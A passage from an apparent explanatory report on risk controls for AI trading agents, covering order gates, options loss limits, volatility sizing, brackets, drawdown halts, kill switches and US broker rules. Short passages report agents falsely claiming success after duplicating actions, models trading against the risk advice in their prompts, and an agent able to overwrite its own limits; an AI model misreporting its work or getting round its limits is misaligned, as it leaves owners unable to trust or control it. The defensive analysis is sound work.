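An order identifier also doesn't prevent duplicate orders if the whole agent runs twice. *Safety Invariants for Agents Orchestrating Irreversible State Transitions* (2026) describes an incident on May 1, 2026, in which an outside service asked an agent to rebalance its holdings, received an error although the request had succeeded, and sent the same request eight seconds later. Two runs would have created separate orders with different identifiers, so a broker would have had no reason to refuse either. The developers fixed this by returning the first result when the same sender repeats an identical request within 30 seconds.

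### Reconciling the account and keeping a log

If an identifier fails to prevent a duplicate purchase, reconciliation detects it afterwards. The software calculates what the account should contain and compares this with what the broker reports. *FIDES-Live* (2026), a method for evaluating trading agents, starts with the cash and holdings before the orders, then applies the recorded purchases, sales and fees. If an account held only $1,000 in cash and the agent bought 24 shares at $10 with no fee, the account should now hold 24 shares and $760. If the broker reports 48 shares and $520, the agent should stop trading until someone has found the cause. The investor can undo the mistake only by selling the extra 24 shares at the current price.

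*FIDES-Live* runs this check on recorded fills, so it tests whether a system's records agree with one another. A live agent has to check its log against the broker's own record. If both sides of the comparison came from the agent's log, the second purchase would be missing from both and the check would pass.

An agent's own account of its work is unreliable. In Li's tests, agents reported success in 90% of the tasks in which they had duplicated an action. Software can also record an action as completed when only the message was delivered. In one of DX Research Group's later tests, 14.9% of tool calls failed even though the connection reported success. The error messages were inside replies that appeared normal.

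For each call to the model, DX Terminal Pro logged the user's settings, the full prompt, the model's reply and reasoning, the tool call, the vault's holdings, the result of the checks and what happened on the blockchain. If a user complains that her agent missed a trade, the developers can use this record to see whether the model misinterpreted the situation, her instructions conflicted, or the checks correctly rejected the order. A list of completed trades would not distinguish these cases, because none of them produces a trade.

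### A second fleet and the limits of both records

The agents in the group's next system, DXAP, trade perpetuals on Hyperliquid, a crypto exchange. Perpetuals are contracts with no expiry date that let traders bet on an asset's price with borrowed money. Traders on one side of a contract regularly pay those on the other. These payments, called funding, keep the contract's price close to the asset's.

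| | DX Terminal Pro | DXAP |
|---|---|---|
| Period covered | February 26 to March 18, 2026 | June 8 to August 15, 2026 |
| Market | 12 memecoins | About 100 perpetuals |
| Money | Real ETH | Mostly simulated accounts of $10,000 |
| Agents | 3,505 funded vaults | 500 to 599 created, with 91 to 117 active at a time |
| Model | Qwen3-235B | Several, mainly qwen3.7-plus |
| Decisions | 7.5 million model calls | 231,638 completed turns, each of which could use several tools |
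| Activity | About 300,000 actions on the blockchain | 14,596 fills |

Most of DXAP's results come from paper trading. Simulated orders filled at the current price with no slippage, which makes trading look cheaper than it is. The simulator also closed losing positions about twice as late as Hyperliquid would have, which makes the accounts look safer. It charged no funding, which could have helped or hurt an agent depending on its side of the contract. The group recorded 5,035 fills with real money, but these came from only six users, in positions of $14 to $2,000. Its analysis combines the simulated and real accounts, with the real trades flagged.

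DX Research Group built and ran both systems and wrote the papers about them. The later paper reports that neither fleet could predict the direction of prices and withdraws three of the group's earlier findings, which makes it more credible than a typical company report. Outsiders can count DX Terminal Pro's swaps because they are on a public blockchain. But rejected orders appear only in the group's logs, so outsiders can't calculate how often the checks blocked an order. The later paper describes the 99.9% settlement rate as an internal figure from a single source. For DXAP, the group publishes summaries and keeps the raw records private because they identify users.

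### Turning a forecast into a trade with separate code

DX Terminal Pro's model chose the token, the direction and the amount, and code then checked its choice. *Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Raven-Agent, which gives the model less to decide. It trades on Polymarket, where a contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. The model estimates the probability that a contract will pay, and ordinary code ranks the opportunities, sets the stakes, applies fixed limits and sends the orders.

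The code calculates stakes with a version of the Kelly formula, which gives the bet size that makes an account grow fastest in the long run if the probabilities are right. For a contract with price q and estimated probability p, the full Kelly bet is (p − q) / (1 − q) of the account. Raven-Agent bets a quarter of this because its probabilities are only estimates. In March 2026, a contract that paid if oil stayed below $100 until the end of the month cost 34.6 cents, and the model put the probability at 82%. The full Kelly bet was 72.5% of the account, so the agent proposed 18.1%.

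The model therefore still has a large influence on the stake. If it had estimated 50%, the same formula would have given about $590, and the code cannot check which estimate is more sensible. The formula limits the stake to a quarter of the account, even if the model is wrongly certain of winning. But Raven-Agent can select four contracts in a round, so four such errors could together commit all the money. Separate caps on each trade, each event and the total invested guard against this.

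Wang and colleagues contrast their design, Raven-Agent, with Prediction Arena, an experiment in which six models traded directly on the exchange Kalshi for 57 days with $10,000 each. The models often traded against the risk advice in their prompts, and only limits enforced in code, such as a cap of 15% of the account in any one market, constrained them. That supports keeping limits outside the model, but it doesn't show that Raven-Agent's whole design is better. Raven-Agent's main test replayed only 59 archived decisions to open a position, from which the full design made 42 trades, and no test has compared the two designs on the same markets.

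The approach also suits prediction markets well. A contract there has two possible payouts, so code needs only one probability from the model to calculate a stake. A stock can end the month at any price, so the model would have to supply much more than one number for code to decide how much to buy.

### Whether a model can check another model

Some developers instead divide the work among several models. In TradingAgents, the models play roles from a trading firm: analysts gather evidence, a trader proposes a position, and risk managers debate it before approval. *Agentic Quantitative Trading* (Hua, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares TradingAgents with 19 other systems. Most of the 20 concentrate on finding trades. Risk management is a core function in nine and order execution in only three. Research papers are also often vague about execution. Xia and colleagues found descriptions of how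 orders were executed for only 47 of the 80 systems tested in live or simulated markets.

A model acting as risk manager can catch mistakes that no simple rule would cover. Because its instructions differ from the trader's, it may notice that a proposed trade ignores the investor's need for cash next week. But its opinion is not independent if both roles use the same model and read the same misleading article, especially if the risk manager sees only the trader's summary of it.

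If a trader model makes 100 bad proposals and a reviewer catches 90% of them, ten get through. But if half of the bad proposals come from a misunderstanding the reviewer shares, it approves all 50 of those. It still catches 90% of the other 50, so 55 get through in total.

*The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) raises this problem about its own design, in which 21 agents propose portfolios and review one another's work. If all the agents use the same model, the apparent diversification across 21 methods may be "a single hidden bet". The paper recommends using models from several developers and mixing them with conventional code. However, different models can still make similar decisions, which limits the benefit. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and measured the part of their decisions not explained by the gap between price and underlying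 value. This part tended to be more similar between more capable models. The models chose trades rather than reviewing them, so the study is only indirect evidence about agents in risk roles.

A reviewer also needs the power to stop an order. Of the 17 multi-agent systems that Hua and colleagues examined, 15 combine the agents' outputs, and only two have an explicit gate that an order must pass. In the others, a risk manager's objection may be just one of several opinions, and the final decision can go against it. AgenticAITA, one of the two with a gate, requires each agent to reply in a fixed format and uses ordinary code to block any order that breaks its safety rules.

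An order gate is code that checks each order against set limits, and the trading agent can't get around a limit by arguing for an exception. The gate can't determine whether a news story is true, so it may still be worth having a model review orders as well. The gate also depends on its data. If it values an order using the same outdated price that misled the agent, it can approve an order far larger than the limit allows.

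## Limits checked before an order is sent

An order gate enforces only the limits its developers write into it. These limits are fixed bounds that the gate checks before an order goes out, and each catches a different kind of mistake. The limits below might suit an investor with a $20,000 account who lets her agent trade large US stocks and a few options.

| Check | Example of a limit | What it stops | What still gets through |
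|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted instruments | 50 named stocks and their options | A memecoin purchase | Far too much of a permitted stock |
| Order size | $2,000 per order | 2,500 shares at $10 when she wanted 25 | Ten orders for $1,500 each |
| Total position | $2,000 in any one stock | A purchase that takes a holding over $2,000 | $2,000 in each of ten companies that rise and fall together |
| Price range | Within 2% of the latest quote | An offer to pay $100 for a stock that trades at $10 | The wrong company at a fair price |
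| Order rate | Ten orders an hour | A loop that sends the same order 500 times | One bad order |
| Leverage | No borrowing | A $40,000 position in a $20,000 account | A risky stock bought with cash |
| Maximum loss | $500 on any options position | A put sold without protection | A long run of small losses |

The gate also needs a rule for when current data is missing. If the latest quote is ten minutes old, the gate can't check whether an order's price is reasonable, and the cautious choice is to reject the order. The gate should also allow orders above the usual size cap when they only reduce a position. Otherwise, if a $2,000 holding grows to $2,600, a $2,000 cap would prevent the agent from selling it all at once.

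### The Lobstar Wilde transfer

Even a crude size limit can prevent a large loss. In February 2026, a developer gave an agent called Lobstar Wilde a crypto wallet holding $50,000, a Twitter account and tools for buying and sending tokens. A stranger then created a token in the agent's name and gave the wallet 5% of the supply. The agent began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of this token and sending it to people who asked for money. On February 22, it sent one person who asked its entire holding of the token, about 52 million.

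*My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, by the agent's developer, pashpashpash, is the most direct evidence of the cause. A tool name exceeded the model provider's 200-character limit. The provider then rejected every further request in that conversation, so the developer had to start a new one. The agent's software normally prompts the model to save important facts before the software shortens a long conversation, but the crash bypassed that step. The agent read its old logs and resumed giving tokens away, but it did not recover the fact that it already owned millions of them, which it had never written to a file.

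Someone then asked for 4 SOL, about $320 in cryptocurrency, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent bought about $300 worth of its token and only afterwards checked its balance. It mistook the 52 million tokens there for the ones it had just bought and sent them all. The developer rules out an exploit or a prompt injection (text planted in material the agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction).

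The developer's explanation accounts for why the agent sent the wallet's whole balance. ChainCatcher reports a rival explanation from a user of X, that the agent misplaced a decimal point and sent 52,439,283 tokens instead of 52,439, but this would match the balance only by coincidence. The developer also had the agent's logs, although the explanation relies on one person's reading of them. The size of the loss is less certain. The developer estimates it at about $450,000, and Finder at about $250,000.

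A $500 cap on each transfer, enforced by the wallet's software, would have blocked this one and still allowed the small gifts. Finder reports that the developer had told the agent to "make no mistakes". Putting the same cap in the agent's prompt would probably have failed, because the agent believed it was sending about $300. For the same reason, the software would have had to value the tokens itself.

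Finder also argues that spending limits and manual approval would not have stopped the transfer, because the agent was not a customer of the platforms that offer them and the mistake took only seconds. The first point is true, but a limit checked before the money moves can stop even a fast mistake. It is harder to make the limit cover every way the agent can move money. Lobstar Wilde made a transfer rather than a trade, so a limit attached only to the trading tools would have missed it.

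### Counting the whole position

A limit on the size of each order does not limit the agent's total position in a stock. Suppose the investor wants no more than $2,000 of her $20,000 in any one stock. Her agent already holds $800 of XYZ and proposes to buy $1,500 more. The order would pass a check on its size alone because it is below $2,000, but the position would reach $2,300. A check that adds the existing holding to the order would reject the purchase or reduce it to $1,200.

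The gate also has to count orders that have not filled yet. Suppose the agent holds no XYZ and places two limit orders for $1,500 each. If the gate counts only filled orders, the holding is still zero when it checks the second order, so both pass. If both then fill, the agent holds $3,000. The gate can avoid this by treating every open order as filled until it expires or is canceled. It also has to check orders one at a time. Otherwise, two copies of an agent could read the account at the same moment and each use the same remaining $1,200.

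Limits on single stocks have a similar gap. An agent that puts $2,000 into each of ten chip makers has invested the whole account in one industry without breaking the limit. A separate cap on the industry would prevent this, but somebody has to decide which companies count as part of it.

### The most an options order can lose

Size limits work poorly for options, because the amount that changes hands at the start is a poor guide to what the seller can lose later. In the spread from Wang and Saxena discussed earlier, an agent sells a $100 put and buys a $95 put as protection. The gate can find the largest possible loss by calculating the result at different stock prices on the day the options expire. The table shows this calculation for one contract of 100 shares, with a premium of $1 per share in both columns.

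| Stock price at expiry | With the protective put | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| $100 or more | $100 gain | $100 gain |
| $97 | $200 loss | $200 loss |
| $95 | $400 loss | $400 loss |
| $80 | $400 loss | $1,900 loss |
| $0 | $400 loss | $9,900 loss |

Once the stock falls below $95, gains on the put the agent bought offset any further losses on the put it sold, so the total loss stops growing. Without the second put, the loss would grow until the stock reached zero, to a maximum of (100 − 1) × 100 = $9,900.

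The result changes in a straight line between one strike price and the next, so the gate only needs to calculate it at zero and at each strike price, and find the line's direction above the highest one. If the agent has sold more calls than it has bought, and owns no shares to cover the difference, the loss grows without limit as the stock rises. An agent that sells one call with a strike price of $100 for $1 per share loses $9,900 if the stock reaches $200 and $19,900 if it reaches $300. A cap of one contract per order would allow this trade, and so would a $2,000 cap on the cash involved, since the order brings in $100.

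Wang and Saxena recommend that brokers calculate the largest possible loss for the whole order and for each leg alone, because one leg may fill before the other. Taken literally, this would block the ordinary $400 spread, since the put the agent sells could lose about $9,900 by itself. The developer of alpaca-options-agent avoids the problem by sending both legs as a single order, so neither can fill without the other. The agent could still leave the sold put uncovered when closing the trade, by selling the protective put first. That order looks like a harmless sale of something the account owns, so the gate has to calculate the loss on the position that would remain.

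Robinhood and Alpaca do not let agents sell uncovered options, which rules out calls with unlimited losses. An agent can still sell the $100 put if the account holds the $10,000 needed to buy the shares. If the stock falls to zero, the customer loses the same $9,900. The ban ensures that she can pay, but it doesn't keep the loss small, so she would still need a maximum-loss limit based on what she can afford.

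### How many options agents have these limits

Of the 26 systems in the survey, 22 can place orders. Ten of those 22 enforce a pre-trade limit outside the model, and four calculate and enforce a maximum loss. Thirteen of the 26 systems, including six of the eight broker interfaces, can lose an unlimited amount. This assumes the customer's account has the highest level of options permission, so an agent connected to a more restricted account could lose less.

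The count of 10 is generous because Wang and Saxena treat mandatory human approval as a pre-trade limit. Interactive Brokers, TradeStation and the Deribit terminal qualify on that basis, and the other seven systems have some other control. Counting approval as a limit also weakens one of the survey's arguments, that four of the 13 systems with unlimited losses have a cap on order size, because three of those four are the systems that rely on approval. Their point that a size cap cannot bound the loss on an uncovered call still holds, since the loss on even one such call has no upper limit.

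In seven other systems, the agent can clear or disable the limit. OpenProphet, an open-source agent, keeps all its limits in one object that the agent can overwrite with a single tool call. Webull has a different fault. Its code contains limits on the value and quantity of an order, but neither function that checks options orders uses them. A customer reading a list of Webull's features could reasonably conclude that the limits protected her.

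In the survey, only Agentic-Trader and alpaca-options-agent enforce both a pre-trade limit and a maximum loss. Agentic-Trader had three GitHub stars, and alpaca-options-agent had none. No broker interface enforces more than three of the survey's 18 safeguards outside the model.

Brokers could fix much of this. They already assess each customer's experience and finances before approving her for particular kinds of options trade, but they don't assess the software that will place the orders. Wang and Saxena propose that brokers approve the agent separately, at a level that excludes uncovered options. This would remove the risk of unlimited losses from all six broker interfaces without any change to the agents' code. They also recommend that an agent's account never borrow against the owner's main account.

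### Sizing a position by volatility

Volatility is how much a price typically moves. Traders usually measure it as the standard deviation of an asset's returns. If the hourly standard deviation is 1%, the price moves by less than 1% in roughly two hours out of three. A $1,000 position in a volatile asset can lose money much faster than a $1,000 position in a calm one.

Volatility-based sizing corrects for this. The trader decides how many dollars she is willing to lose in a typical bad hour, and the software divides that amount by the volatility:

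position size = dollars at risk ÷ volatility

With $20 at risk, the formula allows a $4,000 position in an asset that moves 0.5% an hour and a $1,000 position in one that moves 2%.

The DXAP agents, which trade perpetuals on Hyperliquid, typically used the same leverage however volatile the market was. Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 closed positions into six equal groups by the market's volatility in the 24 hours before the agent entered. Median leverage was 5 times in every group.

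| Group | Hourly volatility (basis points) | Median position | Share liquidated | Median return (basis points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calmest | 30.8 | $3,500 | 0.7% | −10.6 |
| Second | 49.2 | $4,000 | 2.2% | −34.3 |
| Third | 70.3 | $5,000 | 4.6% | −44.5 |
| Fourth | 93.9 | $5,140 | 3.9% | −49.0 |
| Fifth | 121.8 | $5,405 | 3.6% | −54.9 |
| Wildest | 175.2 | $5,000 | 4.3% | −98.2 |

At 5 times leverage, a 1% price move gains or loses 5% of the margin, the money the agent has put up for the position. A price move of one standard deviation over an hour was therefore equal to 1.54% of the margin in the calmest group and 8.76% in the wildest. To face the same risk in the wildest markets as in the calmest, an agent would have needed leverage of 5 × 1.54 ÷ 8.76, or about 0.88. Leverage below 1 means the position is smaller than the money set aside for it, so the agent borrows nothing.

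At 5 times leverage, a 20% fall in price wipes out the margin behind a position betting on a rise. If each hour's move is independent of the last, a typical daily move is about 4.9 times the hourly one (the square root of 24), or 1.5% in the calmest group and 8.6% in the most volatile. A 20% fall is therefore 13 times the typical daily move in the calmest group, but only 2.3 times in the most volatile.

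The agents also took larger positions in more volatile markets, which made the problem worse. A typical hourly move changed the value of the median position by about $11 in the calmest group and $88 in the most volatile. To keep that change at $11 in the most volatile group, the median position would have had to be about $615 instead of $5,000.

### Where the liquidations happened

Exchanges or the simulator liquidated 205 of the 6,400 positions (3.2%), and these accounted for 74% of gross losses. The liquidation rate was six times as high in the most volatile group as in the least volatile, but it was highest in the third group, which was less than half as volatile as the most volatile group. Volatility alone therefore does not explain which positions were liquidated. Its link to returns is clearer. Even without the liquidated positions, the median return fell from −8.5 basis points in the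 least volatile group to −53.6 in the most volatile. Real accounts would probably have had more liquidations, because the simulator closed losing positions late.

Users' settings explained much more. Momentum agents bet that recent price moves will continue. Those whose users had set trading frequency to the maximum accounted for 128 of the 205 liquidations (62%) but held only about 11% of all positions. Roughly 18% of their positions ended in liquidation, compared with about 1.4% of other agents' positions. The 128 liquidations were spread across 70 agents, so one or two faulty agents cannot account for them. Momentum agents with lower frequency settings closed 411 positions without a liquidation.

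Users chose these settings themselves, and those who wanted frequent momentum trades may also have given their agents riskier instructions, so the comparison can't show that lowering the frequency would have saved the accounts. An operator could still apply a lower leverage cap to that combination of settings while looking for the cause.

Leverage also depended much more on users' settings than on market conditions. Each step up the five-point risk slider added about 0.43 to an agent's leverage, and when users specified a leverage figure in their strategy, the agent usually stayed close to it.

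The developers tried to change this by telling the model, in its prompt, to calculate before each trade how far the price could move against the position before liquidation. Agents stated this distance in 45% of the turns in which they opened a position, but they chose the same position sizes whether or not they stated it. Positions with a stated distance ended in liquidation 5.8% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the rest. Barton and colleagues think stating the distance was a sign that an agent was already trading aggressively, which is more plausible than the calculation causing losses. Either way, an agent could calculate the danger correctly and still take the position.

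This is a good reason to put the sizing formula in the trading tool, where the model cannot bypass it. But the formula relies on recent prices, so it gives a token that has barely moved all day its largest position, even if an announcement is about to halve the price. A fixed cap on position size is still necessary for such cases.

Barton and colleagues also tested whether a small language model could pick out dangerous orders after the trading model had written them. When it flagged the riskiest 10% of orders, it caught 71 of the 205 liquidations, compared with 57 for a simpler statistical model that used figures such as leverage. They call the result provisional. Blocking every flagged order would have stopped about eight orders that did not end in liquidation for each one that did, so it might be better to shrink flagged orders than to reject them.

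### What US rules require of brokers

US brokers had to check orders in advance long before language models could place them. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule. The rule covers brokers and dealers that trade directly on an exchange or an alternative trading system, including those that let customers use their access. It also covers brokers and dealers that run an alternative trading system and admit traders who are not brokers or dealers.

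These firms must establish, document and maintain risk controls and supervisory procedures. The controls must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital thresholds and reject orders whose price or size suggests an error, as Rashie (2026) explains in *Type-Checked Compliance*, which proposes checking agents' orders by mathematical proof. Each firm must keep the controls under its "direct and exclusive control". It must test them periodically, and its chief executive must certify them every year, according to FINRA's *Market Access Rule*.

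The duty to check orders falls on the firm with market access, not on the customer or the company that built the customer's agent. A retail broker that passes all its orders to another firm may not have market access itself, in which case the rule applies to the other firm. Lobstar Wilde's wallet had no broker, so the rule didn't require anyone to check its transfer.

A broker can use risk software from an independent supplier. But under 2014 SEC staff guidance, which the National Law Review summarises, it can give control of specific regulatory checks only to a client that is itself a broker-dealer, is better placed to run them and is not trading for its own account. A retail customer's AI application would not qualify.

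The rule gives the customer only weak protection because its aim, according to FINRA's *Market Access*, is to protect the broker's finances, other market participants and the stability of the financial system. A broker might regard a $50,000 order as routine even if the customer wanted her agent to spend $2,000. Wang and Saxena add that the required controls are mostly caps on size, value and credit, which an uncovered option can satisfy. They recommend that brokers also reject agents' orders priced too far from the quoted bid and ask, limit how often agents trade, and tighten the limits as an option nears expiry.

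Firms can also set the required capital and credit thresholds at unreasonable levels, which FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026* lists among FINRA's findings. The rule was nearly two years old when a faulty algorithm at the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012. Rashie mistakenly presents the rule as a response to that loss.

### Limits written as machine-checked proofs

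Rashie proposes that the order gate block any order without a proof that it obeys the rules. The proofs would be written in Lean 4, a programming language for mathematics in which a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof.

A compliance officer writes a rule in English, such as a ban on trades that exceed 10% of the firm's available daily capital. Aristotle, a model from Harmonic, translates the rule into Lean, and the system stores the translation. When an agent later proposes a trade, other software intercepts the tool call, fills in the order size and available capital, and submits the claim that the order obeys the rule. If Lean's kernel verifies the claim, the order goes out. Otherwise the software blocks it and records the reason.

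For the investor with $20,000, the 10% rule sets a limit of $2,000. When her agent proposes to buy $1,500 of XYZ, the kernel checks that 1,500 ≤ 0.10 × 20,000, which is true, so the order goes out. But she already holds $800 of XYZ, and if she meant the rule to cover her whole position, the claim should have been 800 + 1,500 ≤ 2,000, which is false. Both versions are valid Lean, and the English sentence could mean either. "Available" capital could also mean the amount at the start of the day or the amount left after earlier trades.

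Rashie argues that Lean protects against bad translations because it rejects faulty reasoning and Aristotle then repairs the error. That works when the translation contradicts itself or a step does not follow, but a consistent rule with the wrong meaning still passes. Rashie acknowledges that the result is correct only relative to the formal statement, and identifies translation as the system's main vulnerability. An attacker who got Aristotle to label a forbidden action as a permitted one would obtain a valid proof. Rashie's remedies are a fixed dictionary of terms and a trial period in which staff compare the system's verdicts with their own. Both are sensible, but they still rely on people to establish whether the rule is right.

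The Market Access Rule asks for controls that are "reasonably designed" to manage risk, which is less than certainty, and "exclusive control" concerns who runs the checks. Ordinary code can therefore meet the standard as well as a proof can. The paper misreads the rule when it claims that only the certainty of a proof satisfies it, because a filter based on a language model might miss an order.

Rashie reports no tests of the system on trading orders. The figure of 5 microseconds per check comes from Amazon Web Services, which uses Lean to test Cedar, its language for access permissions. For a check as simple as 1,500 ≤ 2,000, a proof adds almost nothing to an ordinary line of code that does the same.

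Proofs are more useful for claims about every possible case, which no finite set of tests can cover. Amazon used Lean to prove that a Cedar rule forbidding access always overrides one that allows it. A broker could prove that the spread with both puts never loses more than $400 at expiry, whatever the stock price. It could also prove that no sequence of accepted orders takes a position over $2,000 at the prices the gate used. This second proof would rule out coding mistakes such as Webull's unused limits, provided every order passes through the gate. But it would assume that the record of the account's holdings is correct. If the record left out the $800 of XYZ, the kernel would correctly verify the $1,500 order, and the investor would again hold $2,300.

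## Controls on open positions and ways to stop an agent

An order gate checks each order before it goes out, but the resulting position can keep losing money for as long as the agent holds it. If the investor's agent buys $2,000 of XYZ, the most her limits allow in one stock, and the price halves, she loses $1,000. If it holds ten such positions and they all halve, she loses $10,000, even though every order obeyed her limits. To reduce such losses, she needs controls that act after the trade.

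| Control | What sets it off | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Stop order | One holding reaches a set price | Sells that holding at the market price |
| Bracket | A position reaches a set loss or a set profit | Closes the position and cancels the unused exit order |
| Drawdown halt | The account falls a set percentage below its highest value | Blocks new positions |
| Monitoring | Trading looks abnormal | Alerts a person, who has to act |
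| Kill switch | A person or an automatic rule | Stops the agent's trading at once |

### Why a stop order at $95 may sell at $88

An investor buys 100 shares at $100 and places a stop order at $95, expecting to lose at most $500. The stock closes at $97. The company announces bad results overnight, and the stock opens at $88. Her stop order sells at the market price, near $88, so she loses about $1,200. A put option with a strike price of $95 would have guaranteed her that price, but she would have paid a premium for the option.

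An order gate that enforces a maximum loss should therefore not calculate that loss as if a stop order will fill at its stop price. With a $500 limit, a gate that did so would have allowed this purchase.

A stop order held by the broker still works if the agent crashes or loses its connection, whereas a stop that exists only as a rule in the agent's software works only while that software is running and checking prices. DX Terminal Pro called its model about every five minutes, and a memecoin can fall a long way between two calls.

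### Brackets and the 6,400 positions

A bracket is a pair of exit orders attached to a position when it is opened, one to cap the loss and one to take the profit. For a purchase at $100, a bracket with a 2% stop and a 4% target consists of a stop order at $98 and a limit order to sell at $104. When one fills, the other has to be canceled. Otherwise the shares might sell at $104, and a later fall to $98 would trigger the leftover stop order to sell shares the account no longer holds.

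The DXAP agents, which traded perpetuals mostly in simulated accounts, were bad at taking profits. Barton and colleagues found that in 43.2% of the 6,400 closed positions, the price moved at least 3% in the agent's favour within 24 hours of entry. Nearly half of those positions still closed at a loss, and only 13.3% kept half of the favourable move.

The researchers then re-ran the same positions with fixed exit rules instead of the agents' own decisions. A bracket with a 2% stop and a 4% target improved the result by an average of 39.0 basis points per position (uncertainty interval 21.3 to 56.5). The interval accounts for the market moves shared by positions opened on the same day. Treating those positions as independent would have made it about 2.5 times too narrow.

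Most of the improvement came from preventing the worst losses. The 205 liquidated positions improved by an average of 717 basis points, which accounts for about 23 of the 39 basis points of average improvement across all 6,400 positions (205 × 717 ÷ 6,400). The other positions improved by an average of 16.6 basis points, with an interval of 2.1 to 30.8.

Eleven of the 16 exit policies tested clearly improved results, so the improvement does not depend on one pair of numbers that happened to work. But even the best policy lost an average of 9.5 basis points per position, with an interval from a loss of 25.1 to a gain of 8.2.

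If a price is equally likely to rise or fall at each step, a bracket that closes a position at a 2% loss or a 4% gain will close it at a loss two times out of three. Two losses of 2% cancel one gain of 4%, so the bracket makes nothing on average before costs. Barton and colleagues use a standard fee of 5.5 basis points each for opening and closing a position, which would turn that into an average loss of 11 basis points per trade. A bracket can stop an agent from holding a losing position until liquidation, but it cannot make a profit for an agent that cannot predict prices.

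A re-run of past positions is also weaker evidence than a live trial, because an agent whose position closed at a 2% loss might have reopened it a few minutes later and lost another 2%. The simulated accounts also had no slippage, whereas a real stop order sells into a falling market and may fill at a loss well over 2%. The 39.0 figure is a good reason to test brackets on live agents, but their actual gain may differ.

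Widening the stops on the most volatile quarter of positions made results worse by 68.9 basis points (interval 17.0 to 115.5), even though ordinary price swings are less likely to trigger wider stops. One possible reason is that the agents did not take smaller positions in volatile markets, so each wider stop allowed a larger dollar loss.

### Positions that opened without protection

A bracket protects a position only if the exit orders exist. In one 48-hour period, DXAP agents opened 35 positions, and 24 of them had no protective order. The system had hit a quota on protective triggers, and the resulting error did not allow a retry. The purchase had already gone through, so the agent held a position with nothing to limit the loss.

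Barton and colleagues recommend combining the entry and its protection in one atomic order, meaning the exchange would accept both parts or neither. They consider this the most valuable change their results suggest. With such an order, the quota error would have prevented the 24 trades instead of leaving them unprotected.

The exit orders should also match the amount that fills. If an agent orders 100 shares and gets only 60, a stop order for 100 would sell 40 shares too many. Where an exchange doesn't offer combined orders, the agent's software can place the exit orders right after the fill, check that the exchange has them and close the position if it doesn't. This is a weaker safeguard because the position is unprotected for the first few seconds and the closing order may also fail.

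### Drawdown halts

Stop orders and brackets cover one position at a time. An agent that loses 2% on each of 50 trades may never hold an unprotected position, but it can still lose much of the account. A drawdown halt responds to the total. Drawdown is the fall in an account's value from its highest point, as a share of that high:

drawdown = (peak value − current value) ÷ peak value

If an account reaches $12,000 and falls to $10,200, its drawdown is 1,800 ÷ 12,000, or 15%. The account then has to gain 17.6% to get back to $12,000, because the gain is calculated on the smaller balance.

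Raven-Agent, a prediction-market agent from Wang and colleagues, stops opening positions when its drawdown passes a threshold. A separate rule closes any position that has lost more than a fixed share of its cost. Both rules run in ordinary code outside the prompt. The main test held every position until the event was decided, so it doesn't show how well the closing rule works.

A halt that only blocks new positions does not cap the drawdown. If the $10,200 account still holds $9,000 in stocks and they fall another 20%, the account drops to $8,400. That is a 30% drawdown, although the agent has not placed an order since the halt. Like a size cap, the halt must let through orders that only reduce a position.

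Deposits and withdrawals can distort the drawdown calculation. If the investor withdraws $1,800 from a $12,000 account, the formula gives a 15% drawdown although she has lost nothing. If she deposits $1,800 after losing the same amount, the formula shows no drawdown. The software has to adjust the peak for each deposit and withdrawal.

Somebody also has to decide when trading can resume. An account that has moved entirely into cash will stay 15% below its peak, so the halt will never lift by itself. If the agent can reset the peak, it can end the halt without anyone's approval.

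### The three jobs of a kill switch

A kill switch is a control outside the model that stops an agent's trading at once. Typing "stop" into a chat doesn't count, because the model has to read the message and obey it. "Stop" can also mean several things.

| Action | What it prevents | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Block new orders | Further decisions by the agent from reaching the market | Waiting orders, which can still fill, and all open positions |
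| Cancel waiting orders | Purchases and sales that have not filled yet | All open positions, possibly without their stop orders |
| Close positions | Further gains or losses on those positions | Cash, after whatever the sale cost |

A kill switch that cancels every waiting order can make an account less safe. If the agent holds XYZ with a stop order to sell at $95, the switch cancels that order too, and the investor may think the account is safe when she has removed its only protection. A better switch would cancel orders that open or increase a position and keep those that reduce one.

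A switch that does all three should block new orders first, or the agent may replace the ones it cancels. It should then cancel the waiting orders and check with the broker which ones filled before the cancellation arrived. It should sell the positions last, because those fills change how many shares the account holds. If it sells 100 shares while an old stop order to sell the same 100 is still active, both sales may fill and leave the account short 100 shares.

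Closing everything can also turn a small problem into a large loss. Suppose an account holds 1,000 shares of a small company that last traded at $10. Buyers are offering $9.90 for 200 shares, $9.50 for the next 300 and $8.80 for another 500. Selling immediately brings in $9,230, which is $770 less than the shares were worth at the last price. If a faulty price feed triggered the switch and nothing was wrong with the position, the investor took that loss unnecessarily. With an options spread, closing the protective leg first could briefly leave her with the uncovered put described earlier.

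Leaving a position open is also risky, especially if it is held with borrowed money. A leveraged position may move towards liquidation while nobody is managing it, and selling part of it may cost less than waiting. A reasonable default is to automatically block new orders and cancel pending ones, keep protective orders in place, and let a person decide whether to sell. The owner could also set rules in advance for gradually reducing leveraged positions.

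In current retail products, pausing an agent may stop new trades without canceling open orders or closing positions. A Robinhood customer can hold up her in-app agent's later trades by turning trade approval back on, but this does not undo trades already made. Disconnecting an outside agent from a broker's MCP server removes its tools for both placing and canceling orders. Orders the broker has already accepted stay open unless the broker or the customer cancels them. DX Terminal Pro users could not place trades themselves, so anyone who wanted to sell a token had to have the agent do it before pausing the agent.

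### Knight Capital, August 1, 2012

Knight Capital took about 45 minutes to stop its malfunctioning trading software, even though people were watching its trading at the time. The fullest account is the SEC's 2013 settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

Knight was a US broker that handled roughly a tenth of all trading in listed US stocks. Its order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In July 2012, Knight was installing new code for a New York Stock Exchange program due to start on August 1. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting in each order, that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left its code on the servers.

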